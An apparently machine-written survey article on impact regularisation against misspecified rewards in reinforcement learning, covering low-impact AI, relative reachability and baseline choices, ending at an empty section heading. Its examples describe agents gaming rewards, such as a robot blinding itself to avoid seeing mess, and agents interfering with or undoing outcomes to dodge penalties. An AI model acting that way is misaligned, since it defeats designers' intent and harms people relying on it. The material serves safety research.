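# Impact Regularisation and Other Remedies for Misspecified Rewards in Safe Reinforcement Learning

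## Side effects, misspecified rewards and the impact penalty

Impact regularisation is a technique in reinforcement learning that subtracts from an agent's reward a penalty for changing the world more than its task requires. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. A reward is misspecified if the designer's rule for assigning it omits or wrongly scores something the designer cares about. An agent that closely follows a misspecified reward can do damage while completing its task. Researchers call such damage a negative side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the task did not require, that no term of the reward covers, and that people mind.

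*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed avoiding side effects as one of five practical research problems for the field. Most of the work since then has used imaginary robots and small simulated worlds, but some recent work uses agents that run on language models. One example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), builds directly on one of the older penalties.

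### The robot and the vase

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) opens with a household robot that has to get from point A to point B as quickly as it can, with a vase on the shortest path. So that an algorithm can work on the problem, researchers describe the room as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The states are the possible arrangements of the room, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. The actions are stepping in some direction or standing still. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current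 state and action, not on earlier ones.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects, each multiplied by γ once for every step of waiting:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning (2024)* gives the usual definitions of two further quantities that recur throughout the subject. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. The action-value function, or Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. An agent that has the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state, and Q-learning estimates these values from experience.

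A made-up example shows why the robot breaks the vase. Suppose B is four steps straight ahead of A, the vase is on the second square, γ is 0.9, and the only reward is 10 on arrival. Walking straight through gives a discounted return of 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. Going round takes two extra steps and gives 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90. These are the Q-values at A of stepping forward and stepping sideways, so the robot steps forward and breaks the vase. The robot may model the vase accurately, since the vase is part of the state. But the reward doesn't depend on the vase, so the robot will break it for even a tiny gain in speed.

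A test world in AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 suite of small simulated worlds made of squares, has much the same structure. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can take a shortcut by pushing the box down into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or make a detour and push it sideways. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals (2026)* uses, the shortcut earns 45 points of visible reward and the detour 43. The true score, which the agent never sees, is 35 for the shortcut and 43 for the detour. Taking the shortcut therefore raises the visible reward by two points but lowers the true score by eight.

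*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* models the designer's real preferences as a reward function $r^*$ that is too complex to write down exactly. The agent instead optimises a proxy $\hat r$ that only approximates $r^*$.

### Side effects, reward hacking and accidents during learning

A misspecified reward can cause more than one kind of failure, and some failures that seem to come from the reward have other causes. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the differences with a fictional office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster, which is a side effect. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the specified reward while defeating its purpose. While still trying out ways to mop, the robot might also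 put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Researchers discuss such accidents under the name safe exploration.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) offers a test for whether a side effect is due to the reward. The side effect is tied to the reward if it would still occur under an oracle that returns the optimal policy for the reward exactly as written, with no learning needed. The broken vase is tied to the reward, because breaking it gives a return of 7.29 and avoiding it gives only 5.90. The wet mop in the outlet is not, because a robot that has electrocuted itself cleans no more floors, so the optimal policy avoids the outlet.

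The robot that switches off its vision also behaves the same way under the oracle, because blindness is the best policy for the reward as written. The test therefore separates failures of the reward from failures of learning, but it does not separate side effects from reward hacking. (Lindner and colleagues use "side effect" broadly enough to include an agent that exploits a flaw in a video game for points.) Those two differ in whether the agent completes the task. The vase-breaking robot reaches B, whereas the blind robot leaves the office dirty.

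An impact penalty does not discourage a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing mess. If anything, it makes this reward hack more attractive, because sitting blind changes the office less than cleaning it would. Amodei and colleagues list separate remedies for reward hacking, such as capping the reward, though they concede that a cap would not stop a robot from closing its eyes either.

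Not all definitions of "side effect" require a misspecified reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) counts any undesired effect that an agent produces in addition to the intended one, and argues that such effects can occur even when the objective is correct. For example, self-driving cars in Boston that were programmed not to run into obstacles stopped for seagulls that refused to move. The objective matched what users wanted, but until the developers added it, the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds. The paper also describes a car that minimises travel time by driving fast through puddles, which soaks pedestrians. In that case, even a perfect optimiser of the objective would soak them. An impact penalty could in principle prevent this if it registers that the pedestrians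 are wet, but it would not help the car stuck behind a seagull, which already has about as little impact as a car can have.

### Why "leave the rest alone" is hard to write

Subtracting points for breaking the vase can protect it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalise every possible disruption in advance.

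Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The task part, $R^{task}$, scores what the designer asked for, and the environment part, $R^{env}$, scores how the agent should behave towards everything else, whatever the task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they are thinking about the task, but the environment part has to cover anything that can happen beyond it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, call this "the much larger space of what not to do", and add that people overlook these preferences because the world already satisfies them. For example, someone who asks a robot to go to the door does not think about keeping the vases intact, because they already are.

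The problem of side effects resembles the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified in 1969 while trying to describe actions in formal logic. They noticed that one has to write down what an action leaves the same, which is nearly everything, as well as what it changes. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example of a robot dropping an object. The object keeps its colour, but a logical system cannot conclude this without an axiom for it. The analogy with rewards is good but not exact, because what does stay the same after an action is a question of fact, while a reward designer needs to know what ought to stay the same, which physics cannot settle.

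Impact regularisation penalises change in general, as a rough stand-in for $R^{env}$, so that the designer doesn't have to list the things the agent should leave alone. The justification is that people have already arranged their homes and offices to suit themselves, so a change nobody asked for is more likely to make things worse than better.

Impact penalties rest almost entirely on the premise that side effects are harmful on average. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that discovers how to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while doing its other work. The agent should do so, but a penalty on change would discourage it. Shah and colleagues likewise object that such penalties fall on all side effects, including ones people want. The premise looks weakest where nobody arranged the starting state, as when a robot is sent into a collapsed building.

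### The general form of the penalty

Lindner and colleagues write the regularised reward as

$$R(s_t) = R_{spec}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $R_{spec}$ is the reward as the designer specified it, $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the state it is compared with. Krakovna and colleagues use the same structure but write β instead of λ. Most proposals in the literature fit this formula and differ in how they fill in its three unspecified parts.

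An impact penalty measures change from a baseline, $b_t$, which is often the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The baseline is only a zero point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance (2026)* points out that in some other fields, a do-nothing baseline is instead the score an agent has to beat.

The deviation measure, $d$, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and it is easy to choose badly. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output, minus a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some of the available reactions give off harmless oxygen and others something toxic. Because the penalty depends only on mass, the agent prefers a reaction with little waste even if most of it is poison. Changing the size of the penalty does not help, because the plant stands idle if the penalty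 is large and may still release the poison if it is small.

The remaining choice is the penalty weight λ, which works like an exchange rate between impact and reward. In the robot example, suppose the deviation measure gives 1 for a smashed vase, charged once on the step when it breaks, and 0 for the robot's own change of place. Walking through the vase now has a return of 7.29 − 0.9λ, while going round still has a return of 5.90, so the robot goes round if λ is above about 1.54. In the other example that Krakovna and colleagues use, an agent has to make an omelette, which it cannot do without breaking eggs. If the omelette also gives a reward of 10 on the fourth step, and the broken eggs also count 1 on the second, the agent cooks as long as λ is below 8.1. With λ between 1.54 and 8.1, the agent spares the vase and breaks the eggs, without being told which damage its task requires.

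A fixed constraint could not do this. Krakovna and colleagues note that if the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can never make the omelette, however large the reward. The range of λ that works here, from 1.54 to 8.1, is wide because the figures are invented. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, who made one of the earliest detailed proposals in 2017, warned that the useful range can be very small.

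### The remedies proposed in 2016

The paper by Amodei and colleagues contains five suggestions against side effects, and later work largely started from them.

The most direct remedy for side effects is to define an impact regulariser by hand or give the agent a limited budget of impact. Amodei and colleagues point out that the simplest version, a penalty on distance from the starting state, would make the agent resist every other source of change, including people's actions. They prefer to compare the world with what would happen under a very passive policy, but passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is not passive. Results may also depend on how the designer encodes the state. For example, a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as continual change.

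An agent could also learn the regulariser by training on many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but both should avoid knocking over furniture. If training stores knowledge of side effects and knowledge of the task in separate parameters, the agent could reuse the side-effect parameters on a new task.

Penalising influence discourages the agent from getting into positions where it could easily do harm. For example, Amodei and colleagues would rather a cleaning robot not carry a full bucket into a server room, even if it has no plan to mop there. One candidate measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible future actions and its future state. Roughly, it measures in bits how many distinguishable futures the agent can choose between. Amodei and colleagues identify three faults in this measure. A button that cuts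 the power to a million homes adds only one bit, since the agent can either press it or not. An agent whose every move somebody writes down has maximal empowerment, even if its impact is slight. And an agent penalised for empowerment might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

Multi-agent approaches are based on the idea that side effects matter because of the harm they do to others, so an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. Amodei and colleagues judged practical systems of this kind to be a long way off. They also suggest a "reward autoencoder", which encourages an agent to act so that an observer can easily infer its goal, on the theory that actions with many side effects would make the goal harder to infer.

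With reward uncertainty, the agent holds a probability distribution over many possible reward functions instead of a single one. If random changes are more likely to be bad than good under that distribution, large changes are bad on average, so the agent has an incentive to avoid them. This approach still requires a baseline to measure changes from.

The hand-defined regulariser led to the main line of concrete proposals, from Armstrong and Levinstein's work to relative reachability and then attainable utility preservation. Several rival remedies draw on ideas that also appear on the 2016 list.

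### A scale of evidence

Amodei and colleagues also sketched how somebody might test a regulariser. Build a toy environment with a simple goal and many obstacles ("a bunch of vases"), and shuffle the obstacles in every episode so that the agent cannot just memorise them. If that works, move to real environments, and after that look for transfer to totally new applications. A scale of five grades, in the same spirit, makes it possible to compare remedies that have come very different distances:

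1. Argued. Someone has described the remedy and given reasons or thought experiments in its favour, with no theorem and no working agent.
2. Proved. A theorem states what the remedy guarantees and under which assumptions. The grade holds only where those assumptions hold.
3. Tested in gridworlds. Someone has run an agent with the remedy in small worlds whose states a computer can list in full, and has measured the side effects as well as the task.
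4. Tested in large environments or benchmarks. The world has too many states to list, so the agent has to generalise, or the tasks come from a test set that many researchers share.
5. In use in deployed systems. An operator relies on the remedy in a product or service whose mistakes affect real people or property, and there is a public record of it.

Each remedy gets the highest grade at which it has succeeded. For the tested grades, success means that an agent with the remedy did better than the same agent without it, so a failed trial in a large environment does not raise a remedy from grade three to grade four. The grades are ordered by closeness to real use rather than logical strength. A theorem covers every environment that meets its assumptions, while a gridworld experiment covers only the gridworlds tested. However, the experiment shows that the remedy can be built, which a theorem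 may not.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues supported all five suggestions only with arguments and hypothetical examples, and called them preliminary ideas.

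## Low-impact AI: the proposal of Armstrong and Levinstein

The general formula leaves the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight λ open. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, fill them in with a much more capable machine in mind than a household robot, namely a very powerful AI with a carelessly worded goal. If the goal is to filter the spam in an email account, shutting down the internet achieves it. If the goal is to cure a patient's cancer, killing her and destroying every cell in her body achieves that too. A designer can add exceptions, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein would rather penalise the AI for having a large effect on anything, so they give it the utility function

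$$U = u - \lambda R$$

Here $u$ scores the task, $R$ measures impact, and λ is the penalty weight, which Armstrong and Levinstein write as μ. They want $u$ to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, and $R$ to have no maximum. If an AI earned a point for every paperclip without limit, enough paperclips would always outweigh the penalty.

### A world in which the AI never started

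The baseline is the world in which nobody succeeded in switching the AI on. To make this a definite event, Armstrong and Levinstein propose sending the start signal along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that it fails. The AI compares its forecast of the future given X with its forecast given ¬X. A conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is, so the comparison still makes sense if the designers make X almost certain. Armstrong had sketched this device in an earlier forum post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, where a random event might erase the AI's source code on its way through the wire. He noted that the AI would still need to locate X in its own picture of the world.

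The measure compares forecasts, which matters when small causes have large effects. Suppose an election is very close, and the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter who backs Alice instead of Bob partly because he got apricots instead of biscuits. Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have predicted that, so Alice's chance of winning was about the same given X as given ¬X, and the breakfast counts as low impact.

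If the signal fails, the designers will probably try again. The "off" world then soon contains the same AI, so the AI's impact looks smaller than it is. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to separate techniques for making the AI disregard such later attempts. They also put the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Otherwise people's reactions to a running AI would count as part of its impact, whatever it did.

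### Measuring the difference

Armstrong and Levinstein call their first measure "twenty billion questions". The designers pick a huge and varied list of coarse features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on every feature fall into the same cell and count as the same world. If $V_w$ is the list of feature values in world $w$, the penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

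$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

In a toy world with two features, each either high or low, the four possible combinations each have probability 0.25 without the AI. An AI that nudges these to 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 has an $R$ of 0.01. An AI that seizes control and holds both features high, so that this combination has probability 0.97, has an $R$ of 0.72. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that with billions of features, an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI estimates the features itself, so nobody has to measure them, but the designers must leave out any that depend too directly on X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption.

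The formula works less well with many features than with two. If 1,000 yes-or-no features are all coin flips without the AI, each cell has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A disaster that fixes 500 of them and leaves the rest random raises the probability of each cell that remains possible to only 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, so $R$ is practically zero. Adding up the differences over all cells would catch this disaster, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" versions of the maximum could work. However, both versions have a ceiling because probabilities cannot exceed 1, and once an AI reaches it, further damage does not increase the penalty.

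Their next measure uses a large set of utility functions, $\mathcal{U}$, each of which ranks possible worlds by a different standard. The penalty is the largest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them, given any selection $S$ from a large set of other facts about the world:

$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\, S} \left| E(u' \mid S, X) - E(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

If the AI's impact is low, the news that it was on should be no more important than any other piece of news. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a set of utility functions that probably covers everything humans may really care about, with various other functions added as a precaution.

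The third measure treats low impact as being hard to detect. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving record probably had very little impact. For an AI, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who examines the world 50 years later and tries to work out whether the AI was ever on. With all the data, the reasoner might always succeed, so they ask what random fraction of the data it would need before the evidence favoured one answer by more than ten to one. The reasoner would need only a tiny sample to detect an AI that had remade the planet, but might need nearly all the data to detect a discreet one. As printed, $R$ equals this fraction, which would penalise discretion. The intended penalty is presumably something like one minus the fraction.

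Armstrong and Levinstein also consider comparing only the shape of the two forecasts, since a powerful AI pursuing a goal should make the future less spread out. The usual measure of the gap between distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because X is certain in one forecast and impossible in the other. Some bounded measures might work, but they worry that an AI could produce a future that matches the baseline's shape and still serves only its own goal.

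### Turning the dial

The simplest way to get useful work from such an AI is to start with λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower λ until the AI does something helpful. Armstrong and Levinstein think this is unsafe, because a designer could lower λ a million times while the AI does nothing, then skip the useful range and enter the dangerous one in a single step.

For example, suppose the AI does nothing when λ is above 0.38, works safely between 0.32 and 0.38, and causes harm below 0.32. If a designer starts at 1 and lowers λ in steps of 0.1, the AI does nothing at 0.4 and causes harm at 0.3. Any step smaller than 0.06 would reach the safe range, but the designer doesn't know how wide that range is. Lindner and colleagues point out that the other common ways of tuning such a parameter have the same problem. Finding the width by trial requires lowering λ until the AI causes harm.

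Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that a designer might reach the harmful range without recognising it, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that people do not. There may also be no safe range. If the AI does anything noticeable, people will report and comment on it, which could affect economic policy or the future of AI development. An AI that predicts this will count even a modest success as a large impact.

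### Letting the useful effects through

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to exempt the effects they want. One is to leave the AI's message out of the penalty. A backup system sends a random message if the AI is off, so every possible message has some probability whether the AI is on or off. The AI then compares the world where it is on with the world where it is off, given that the same message was sent in both. This discourages it from affecting the world by any other route, but the message itself can still be very dangerous.

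A stricter version depends on an announcement. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a stock is picked at random if the AI is off. If the recommended stock beats all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good, and the AI has to keep its impact low compared with a world in which a random pick led to the same announcement. A random pick would be the best stock one time in a thousand, so the comparison world is not a strange one. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a result that could have happened anyway more likely.

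They also suggest dividing a task between two AIs. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate to deflect it. One AI, Alice, supplies x and cares only about worlds in which the other, Bob, is off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the correct x has a low impact. Bob reasons the same way about y, and together they hit the asteroid. The scheme fails if the two can observe each other, because Alice would then have to act as if Bob were off while seeing that he is on, and her behaviour would become undefined.

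Without such a design, two AIs can have a large combined impact even though each concludes that it makes no difference, because the other would finish the job if it stopped. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the others' existence and outputs, but they call this a patch that doesn't prove there are no other problems.

### Atoms, orbits and weather

At a fine enough level of detail, every action changes everything. Even moving a hand shifts atoms, which shift other atoms, and the differences spread. *Low impact*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment, explains that if a penalty counts every variable an action influences at all, every action gets the same maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. This problem might not show up in testing, because a weak AI with a crude model of the world would think that most actions leave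 most things alone. The penalty would stop restraining the AI only once it became capable enough to learn otherwise.

The coarse features are meant to prevent this, but the designers have to choose them. Suppose they pick large physical objects, such as mountains and planets. Naiff and Goel report an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial mass in comparison. An AI with this penalty could therefore accept a human catastrophe in order to correct an orbit.

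Chaotic systems such as the weather cause problems even when the features are sensible, because tiny disturbances in them grow. Lindner and colleagues explain that if an agent compares the actual world with one specific world in which it did nothing, ordinary movements can look like large impacts. Suppose cleaning a floor earns 10 points, but any action, even one step, eventually changes 100 weather features, each with a penalty of λ. If λ is above 0.1, the total penalty exceeds the reward and the robot stands still. If λ is below 0.1, the robot cleans, but flooding the flat downstairs changes only one more feature and adds less than 0.1 points of penalty, which a small gain in speed can outweigh.

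Comparing forecasts avoids much of this, because effects that the AI cannot predict average out. But the better the AI is at predicting, the more of its effects count. Lindner and colleagues do not think limiting its foresight is a good solution, since an agent needs foresight to avoid side effects. The Arbital article raises the opposite worry, that an AI might be free to release poison as long as it does not know who will get hurt. The coarse-feature measure partly addresses this, because the AI can foresee a rise in the number of poisoned people without knowing their names. This works only if that number, or something correlated with it, is on the list of features.

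### Can anyone define low impact without human values?

If the list has to reflect what people care about, the proposal loses some of its appeal. The Arbital article expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that an AI could learn without a full account of good and bad. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, for example, the task is to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a particular plate "and do nothing else". The AI has to be powerful, because copying the strawberry would take technology far beyond what exists, and it has to be low-impact to stop there. But the atoms have to come from somewhere, so "nothing else" must mean nothing else that matters, and the instruction does not specify what matters. Some critics also doubt that the problem is a good test, since an AI that cared about people would not do nothing else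 while they died.

Armstrong (2019) argues in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* that a purely formal definition of low impact is impossible. He imagines an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, red or blue light. The fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war, and its makers can't remember which. War obviously seems to have the higher impact, but it becomes the low-impact choice under a utility function that assigns an enormous loss to any yellow light in that room during that hour. A definition of low impact has to rule out such functions, and Armstrong thinks that this takes some knowledge of human values. He applies the objection to his own earlier work.

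A commenter replied that people still get good results in many fields with formal impossibility results of this kind, and that an AI with natural concepts probably would not take the yellow-light function seriously. Armstrong answered that deciding which functions are reasonable was the step he was asking for. Under his later post, *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*, another commenter accepted that a safe AI must contain some information about human values but called this "a very weak conclusion", because even the language model GPT-3 already contained a great deal of it.

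A similar exchange concerned whitelisting, a method that lets an agent make approved kinds of change and penalises the rest. One participant argued that an AI with a good enough model of its user's values to "make money" safely would not need a separate mechanism against side effects. The proposer replied that people may not be sure the AI's values are right, so an impact measure is worth having as a second line of defence. Another participant worried about how an agent would generalise from its approved changes. After seeing a few tiles repainted, it should conclude that it may paint any tile any colour. But an agent approved to switch traffic lights from red to green should not conclude that it may also switch them from green to red, and the two cases differ only in what the colours mean to people.

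The orbit and yellow-light examples make a strong case that no formula can ignore what people care about, but they don't show that the necessary information is hard to get. Armstrong thinks this information is strictly easier to specify than a full account of human values, since people of all political persuasions agree that a robot should spare the vases and need not preserve the air currents in the room. Naiff and Goel similarly argue that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, though not on whether it was good. It is less clear whether the AI would apply such knowledge reliably. In a discussion under the *Low impact* article, one participant suggested giving the agent enough information to predict human judgements, without an explicit list of things to avoid. The reply was that teaching the agent this category might fail, particularly in odd cases that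 a strongly optimising AI would seek out.

### Whether anyone has built it

Armstrong and Levinstein proved no theorems about their measures and ran no experiments. They also left open what happens if an AI that calculates its own penalty changes the part of itself that calculates it. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no concrete impact penalty that compared probabilities as Armstrong and Levinstein suggest. Naiff and Goel later rewrote the coarse-feature measure for a Markov decision process, using a fixed list of functions that each map a state to a number, but they presented such formulas as illustrations and first steps.

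The closest relative they identify is a 2022 penalty by Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse and colleagues, which also measures distance between lists of features. At each step, the penalty is γ times the new distance from the baseline, minus the old distance. Over a whole run, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the distance of the final state remains. The penalty uses Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse features but does not compare a world with the AI on to a world with it off.

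No working version of the original proposal is known. On the scale of evidence it stays at the first grade, argued.

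## Relative reachability: penalising lost options

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty needs a forecast of the whole world, with and without the AI. In a 2018 paper, revised in 2019, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty that a computer can calculate exactly if the world is small enough. Their idea is that damage takes away options. A robot that has broken a vase beyond repair can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Relative reachability (RR) compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the room as it would be if the agent had done nothing.

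Victoria Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that she wanted to know what a measure would do in a specific example, because otherwise the idea was not grounded. The host, Daniel Filan, agreed that running code is less error-prone than reasoning. While preparing for the interview, he had realised he had been wrong about what relative reachability does in one of his own test cases, because he had missed part of the definition.

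### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ depends on how many steps the agent needs to get there. If $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps under policy π, then

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability, separate from the one for the task reward. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.9, the agent's present state has a reachability of 1, a state three steps away has 0.73, and a state it can never reach has 0. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, distance has no effect, and a state's reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach it.

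The simplest penalty of this kind is unreachability, which measures how hard it is to get from the current state $s_t$ to the baseline state $b_t$:

$$d_{UR}(s_t, b_t) = 1 - R(s_t; b_t)$$

Unreachability hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does something that cuts it off from the baseline for good. An agent that breaks a hundred vases then pays no more than an agent that breaks one. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault magnitude insensitivity. RR avoids it by averaging the loss over every state in the set of states $\mathcal{S}$:

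$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(R(b_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\right)$$

Each term subtracts one state's current reachability from its reachability in the baseline. Because of the maximum with 0, the agent receives a penalty when the state is less reachable than in the baseline, but no reward when it is more reachable.

Suppose a robot moves among eight free cells, with two vases on shelves beside them. Each vase is either whole or broken, so there are 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. With $\gamma_r = 1$ and both vases whole in the baseline, the robot can reach all 32 states from the baseline. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the 16 states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 16/32 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only 8 states, and the penalty is 24/32 = 0.75. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so if the robot has to break one vase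 to do its task, unreachability gives it no reason to spare the other, whereas under RR breaking the second vase adds 0.25 to the penalty.

RR still becomes less sensitive as damage accumulates. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so its penalty is half that of the one before. In a room with ten vases, the penalty is 0.5 for the first and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent that has already done a lot of damage has little reason to stop. The penalty is also the same for breaking a cheap jar as for breaking a Ming vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, which could come from human feedback.

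The choice of $\gamma_r$ affects the penalty for damage the agent can repair. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, the agent receives no penalty for breaking a vase that it can glue back together. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99, one of the values used in the experiments, breaking a vase that takes 20 steps to repair lowers the reachability of states with an intact vase by about 18%.

RR also penalises damage that a penalty on lost empowerment, the measure of influence on the 2016 list, would miss. If an agent swaps a dish of sushi for a vase and destroys the vase in the process, it loses some options and gains equally many others, so its empowerment may stay the same. RR compares the two situations state by state, so the states the agent gains do not make up for the ones it loses.

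### Three baselines

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines.

The starting state is an obvious baseline, and earlier methods for safe exploration used it by requiring the agent to keep a way back to the start. It works well if only the agent changes the world. If other things change too, the agent is also penalised for those changes, so it can lower its penalty by preventing them, a behaviour called interference. Krakovna and colleagues built a small level to test for this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, moving one square each time the agent acts. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state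 that contains it. An agent with the starting-state baseline is penalised for that loss, so it has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt.

With the inaction baseline, the agent compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can cause undesirable offsetting, where the agent undoes its own achievement. In another level, a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent may be penalised for it on every remaining step. Its best plan is then to take the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt. Leike, Martic and colleagues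 (2017) had already warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent with a naive do-nothing baseline might restore the default outcome after achieving its goal.

The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced for attainable utility preservation, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step only. The agent is therefore penalised for saving the vase only once, on the same step as the reward. After that, the baseline includes the intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also has no incentive to interfere with the sushi, because the customer would eat it whether or not the agent acted on any given step.

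### Delayed effects

Comparing one step at a time can miss damage that happens later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline. RR should catch this particular case, because no later action can save a falling vase, so the agent can no longer reach states where the vase is whole as soon as it lets go.

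Damage that the agent could still prevent is harder to penalise. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end two steps later. The agent loses no options by putting the vase there, because it can still take it off. When the vase falls, the agent is doing nothing, which is what the baseline assumes. The agent therefore receives little or no penalty for breaking the vase.

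The remedy is to simulate the future from both states. In an inaction rollout, the agent does nothing from some point on, and a model of the environment predicts what follows. Krakovna and colleagues replace each reachability in the formula with a weighted average over such a rollout:

$$RV_s(x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R(x_k; s)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from state $x$. In the belt example, take γ as 0.9 and $\gamma_r$ as 1, and let $s$ be any state with a whole vase. If the vase never goes on the belt, the average is 1. If it does, only the first two terms are nonzero, and the average is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent is therefore penalised for a loss of 0.81 on each such state as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. If the vase takes 20 steps to fall, the loss is only 0.12, so with this discount factor the penalty is much smaller for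 slow damage than for fast damage. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single future step, which is simpler to compute but ignores anything that happens after it.

Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after its current action. If an agent considers jumping, for example, the rollout has it leave the ground and then take no action to land, so it is penalised for a bad fall it did not intend to take. They suggest using some other policy for the rollout, such as the agent's current one. This would allow for the landing, but the penalty would depend on a policy that changes throughout training. An agent could also avoid the penalty for a risky action because it expects to repair the damage afterwards, which is only safe if it then does so.

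Rollouts do not settle which baseline to use either. Krakovna and her co-authors argued in 2020 that the stepwise baseline removes both desirable and undesirable offsetting, and they returned to comparing with inaction from the start.

### The gridworld experiments

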